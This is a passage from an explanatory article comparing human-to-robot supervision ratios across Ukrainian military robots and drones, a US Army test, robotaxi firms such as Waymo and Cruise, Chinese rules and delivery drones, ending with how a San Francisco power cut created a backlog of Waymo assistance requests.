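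The Army chose that ratio when it designed the test, so the test doesn't show that one person would have failed. But the ratio reflects a real problem, because the driver needs to look at the ground ahead while the gunner may need to look sideways at a tree line. The Army hoped that better software would eventually let one soldier control several vehicles, but it halted the programme in 2025.

Drone software has reduced the crew further. In September 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Ukrainian unit used software from the company Swarmer to coordinate attacks. A typical mission used three drones, one for reconnaissance and two carrying bombs, and three people: a planner, an operator and a navigator. An officer said the same mission would have taken nine people without the software.

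If that is right, the software cuts the number of soldiers needed by two-thirds, but there is still one person per drone. The company had also tested 25 drones together. That test shows more about whether the software can coordinate the drones than about how many people a unit would need to launch, supervise and replace them in combat. Drones also avoid the ditches and mud that take up so much of a ground robot operator's time.

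### Robotaxis and delivery drones

Civilian companies report many more robots per person. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told the US senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, though fewer if some of the cars were parked. The assistants send information when a car's software requests it, such as whether a lane is closed, but the car continues to drive itself.

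Cruise, Waymo's former rival, reported a lower number in 2023, with one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. It said the cars received assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At those rates, an assistant would be busy between 30% of the time (15 cars at the lower rate) and 80% of the time (20 cars at the higher rate). The company therefore kept some people free in case several cars needed help at once.

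The *New York Times* reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations staff per car. At that ratio, 400 cars would need about 600 staff, although only 20 to 27 assistants would be on duty.

Regulators can be stricter than companies about how many vehicles one person may supervise. Guidelines from China's Ministry of Transport in 2023 called for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. The Chinese company Pony.ai said in 2025 that it aimed to have one remote assistant per 30 cars by the end of the year. The two jobs may differ, and Pony.ai's statement doesn't show that it reached its target.

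Delivery drones have similar ratios. Wing, another Alphabet company, is reportedly allowed to have one pilot oversee up to 32 drones in Texas, though a pilot may have only three in the air on a quiet afternoon. A rule that the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed in August 2025 would let a delivery company have up to 100 active drones under its simpler form of approval. That limit applies to the company's fleet, not to the number of drones one person oversees.

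| Operation | People and vehicles | Who the figure counts | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92nd Assault Brigade | At least 3 people, 1 robot | Driver, navigator and delivery | Reporter's account of a mission |
| 32nd Mechanized Brigade | 10 people, 5 robots | Pilots, including relief | Commander's account |
| US Army, Fort Carson | 8 people, 4 robots | Operators only | Army test |
| Unit using Swarmer | 3 people, 3 drones | Mission crew | Officer's account |
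| Waymo | About 70 people, 3,000 cars | Remote assistants on duty | Company's staffing figure |
| Cruise | 1 person, 15 to 20 cars | Remote assistants | Company's staffing figure |
| Chinese guidelines | 1 person, at most 3 cars | Remote safety operators | Official limit |
| Wing | 1 person, up to 32 drones | Pilots | Reported ceiling |
| Pony.ai | 1 person, 30 cars | Remote assistants | Company's target |

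No outside body seems to have counted the staff in any of these operations over a normal week. The companies want to look efficient to investors, and a Ukrainian commander who wants more soldiers may have reason to describe the work as demanding. Even so, the gap between one robot and 43 cars is too large for exaggeration to explain.

### Why civilian vehicles need fewer people

A robotaxi drives most of its route without anyone watching. Its company has mapped the roads in detail, and they have lane markings, reliable phone coverage and traffic that mostly follows the rules. The car also detects many of its own problems and signals for help.

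The car can usually stop while it waits. A stopped taxi annoys its passenger, and other people too if it blocks a junction, but nobody is trying to attack it. A delivery drone can hover, fly home or land instead, and it has few obstacles to avoid on the way.

Waymo's ratio would not work for the supply robots in the earlier queue calculation, which run alone for an average of 300 seconds and then need 45 seconds of help. Helping 43 such robots promptly would take 5.6 operators working without a break. One operator could keep up with 43 robots only if each ran alone for more than half an hour between 45-second interventions, and even then the operator would have no time to spare.

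Civilian companies also depend on their vehicles not all needing help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

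A jammer on a supply road could produce the same kind of backlog, but the crew would have less time to clear it.
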